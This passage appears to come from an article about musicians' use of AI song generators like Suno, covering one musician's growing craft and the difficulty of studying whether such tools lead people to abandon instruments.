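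Using Suno made Sturm notice lyrics, which he had never paid much attention to, and nearly all the music he has made since includes a voice. It also led him to take up video editing and to play deliberately unpractised violin on his second album, which he made partly to show that he could do something the generators couldn't. He fears relying on them too much and missing the chance to develop his craft. He borrows a test from Maya Ackerman, a professor who spoke at a conference on AI and music: if an artist isn't growing or becoming more able by using an AI tool, it may not be doing them any good.

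Most of the musicians who used Rhapsody Refiner didn't expect to become dependent on it, because it gave them only fragments. Suno gives people complete songs, so the musicians' confidence doesn't apply to it.

Even a sharp change in guitar sales or lesson enrolments would be hard to interpret, since prices, school budgets and fashion affect them as well. Finding teenagers who started using Suno and then quit an instrument would not be enough either, because Shulman's users may mostly be people who never played, and about half of young musicians stop by 17 anyway. A convincing study would give a free subscription to some beginners, chosen at random, and not to others, and count who was still playing two years later. It would also need a second group, of people who had never played, to see how many of them started.
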